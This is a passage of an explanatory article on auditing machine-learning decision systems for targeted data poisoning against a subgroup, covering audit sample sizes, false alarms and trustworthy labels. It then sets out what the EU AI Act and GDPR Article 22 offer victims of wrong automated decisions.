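An attack on a whole group is much easier to see in the group's own results than in overall accuracy. If the group's error rate is normally 5%, an audit of 200 of its cases would find about 10 errors, and usually between 4 and 16. An attack that raised the rate to 45% would produce about 90 errors, too many to be chance. A subtler attack that raised it to 8% would be harder to detect, because it would produce about 16 errors, which could still be chance.

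The auditor has to select the 200 cases from within the group. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 200 applicants would contain about two members, and the auditor would have to sample about 20,000 to find 200 members.

The auditor must also know which group to examine. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, and if the test for each raises a false alarm 1% of the time, about ten unaffected groups will look suspicious. The attacker may have chosen a cluster of similar inputs that matches no recorded attribute. Auditors can cluster their own data the same way and check each cluster, though their clusters may differ from the attacker's.

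Some of the relevant attributes, such as ethnicity and health, are legally sensitive. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data won't work. They must delete the data afterwards. The amendment explicitly creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category, or for organisations that use AI rather than supply it.

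Finally, the audit needs correct labels that the attacker couldn't alter, unlike the poisoned validation labels in the chest X-ray study. A hospital could ask radiologists to label a fresh sample without seeing the model's output. This is harder for lenders, because they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. They would have to ask experts to reassess some refusals, or approve a few of the refused applicants at random and see whether they repay.

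### What EU law gives a victim

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may not cover an insider authorised to edit files, although a separate paragraph requires resilience to errors and faults in general.

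The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore use an exempt system to assess job applicants for years.

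Annex III also leaves out systems that detect financial fraud and those that only confirm a claimed identity. Article 15 would therefore usually not protect customers when a bank wrongly blocks their account or an impostor uses their face to log in.

The Act sets no minimum for robustness, so the level required depends heavily on technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which it keeps up to date, only one of the requested standards had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Article 15 and try to connect its legal terms with those of machine learning research. A provider may be able to meet the article's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on the security of digital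 products.

Article 15 places a duty on providers but gives victims no right to a corrected decision or to compensation. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which could help a victim spot a false entry in their file. Victims may not be able to rely on this right before December 2027, when the rules that classify these systems as high-risk take effect.

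Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already offers more practical help. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the operator relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result without having to prove, or even suspect, an attack.

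The right not to be subject to solely automated decisions is weaker when an employee makes the final decision after seeing the label. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU is revising the GDPR. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU institutions will negotiate with each other next. The existing right to contest automated decisions continues to apply until they adopt a new text.
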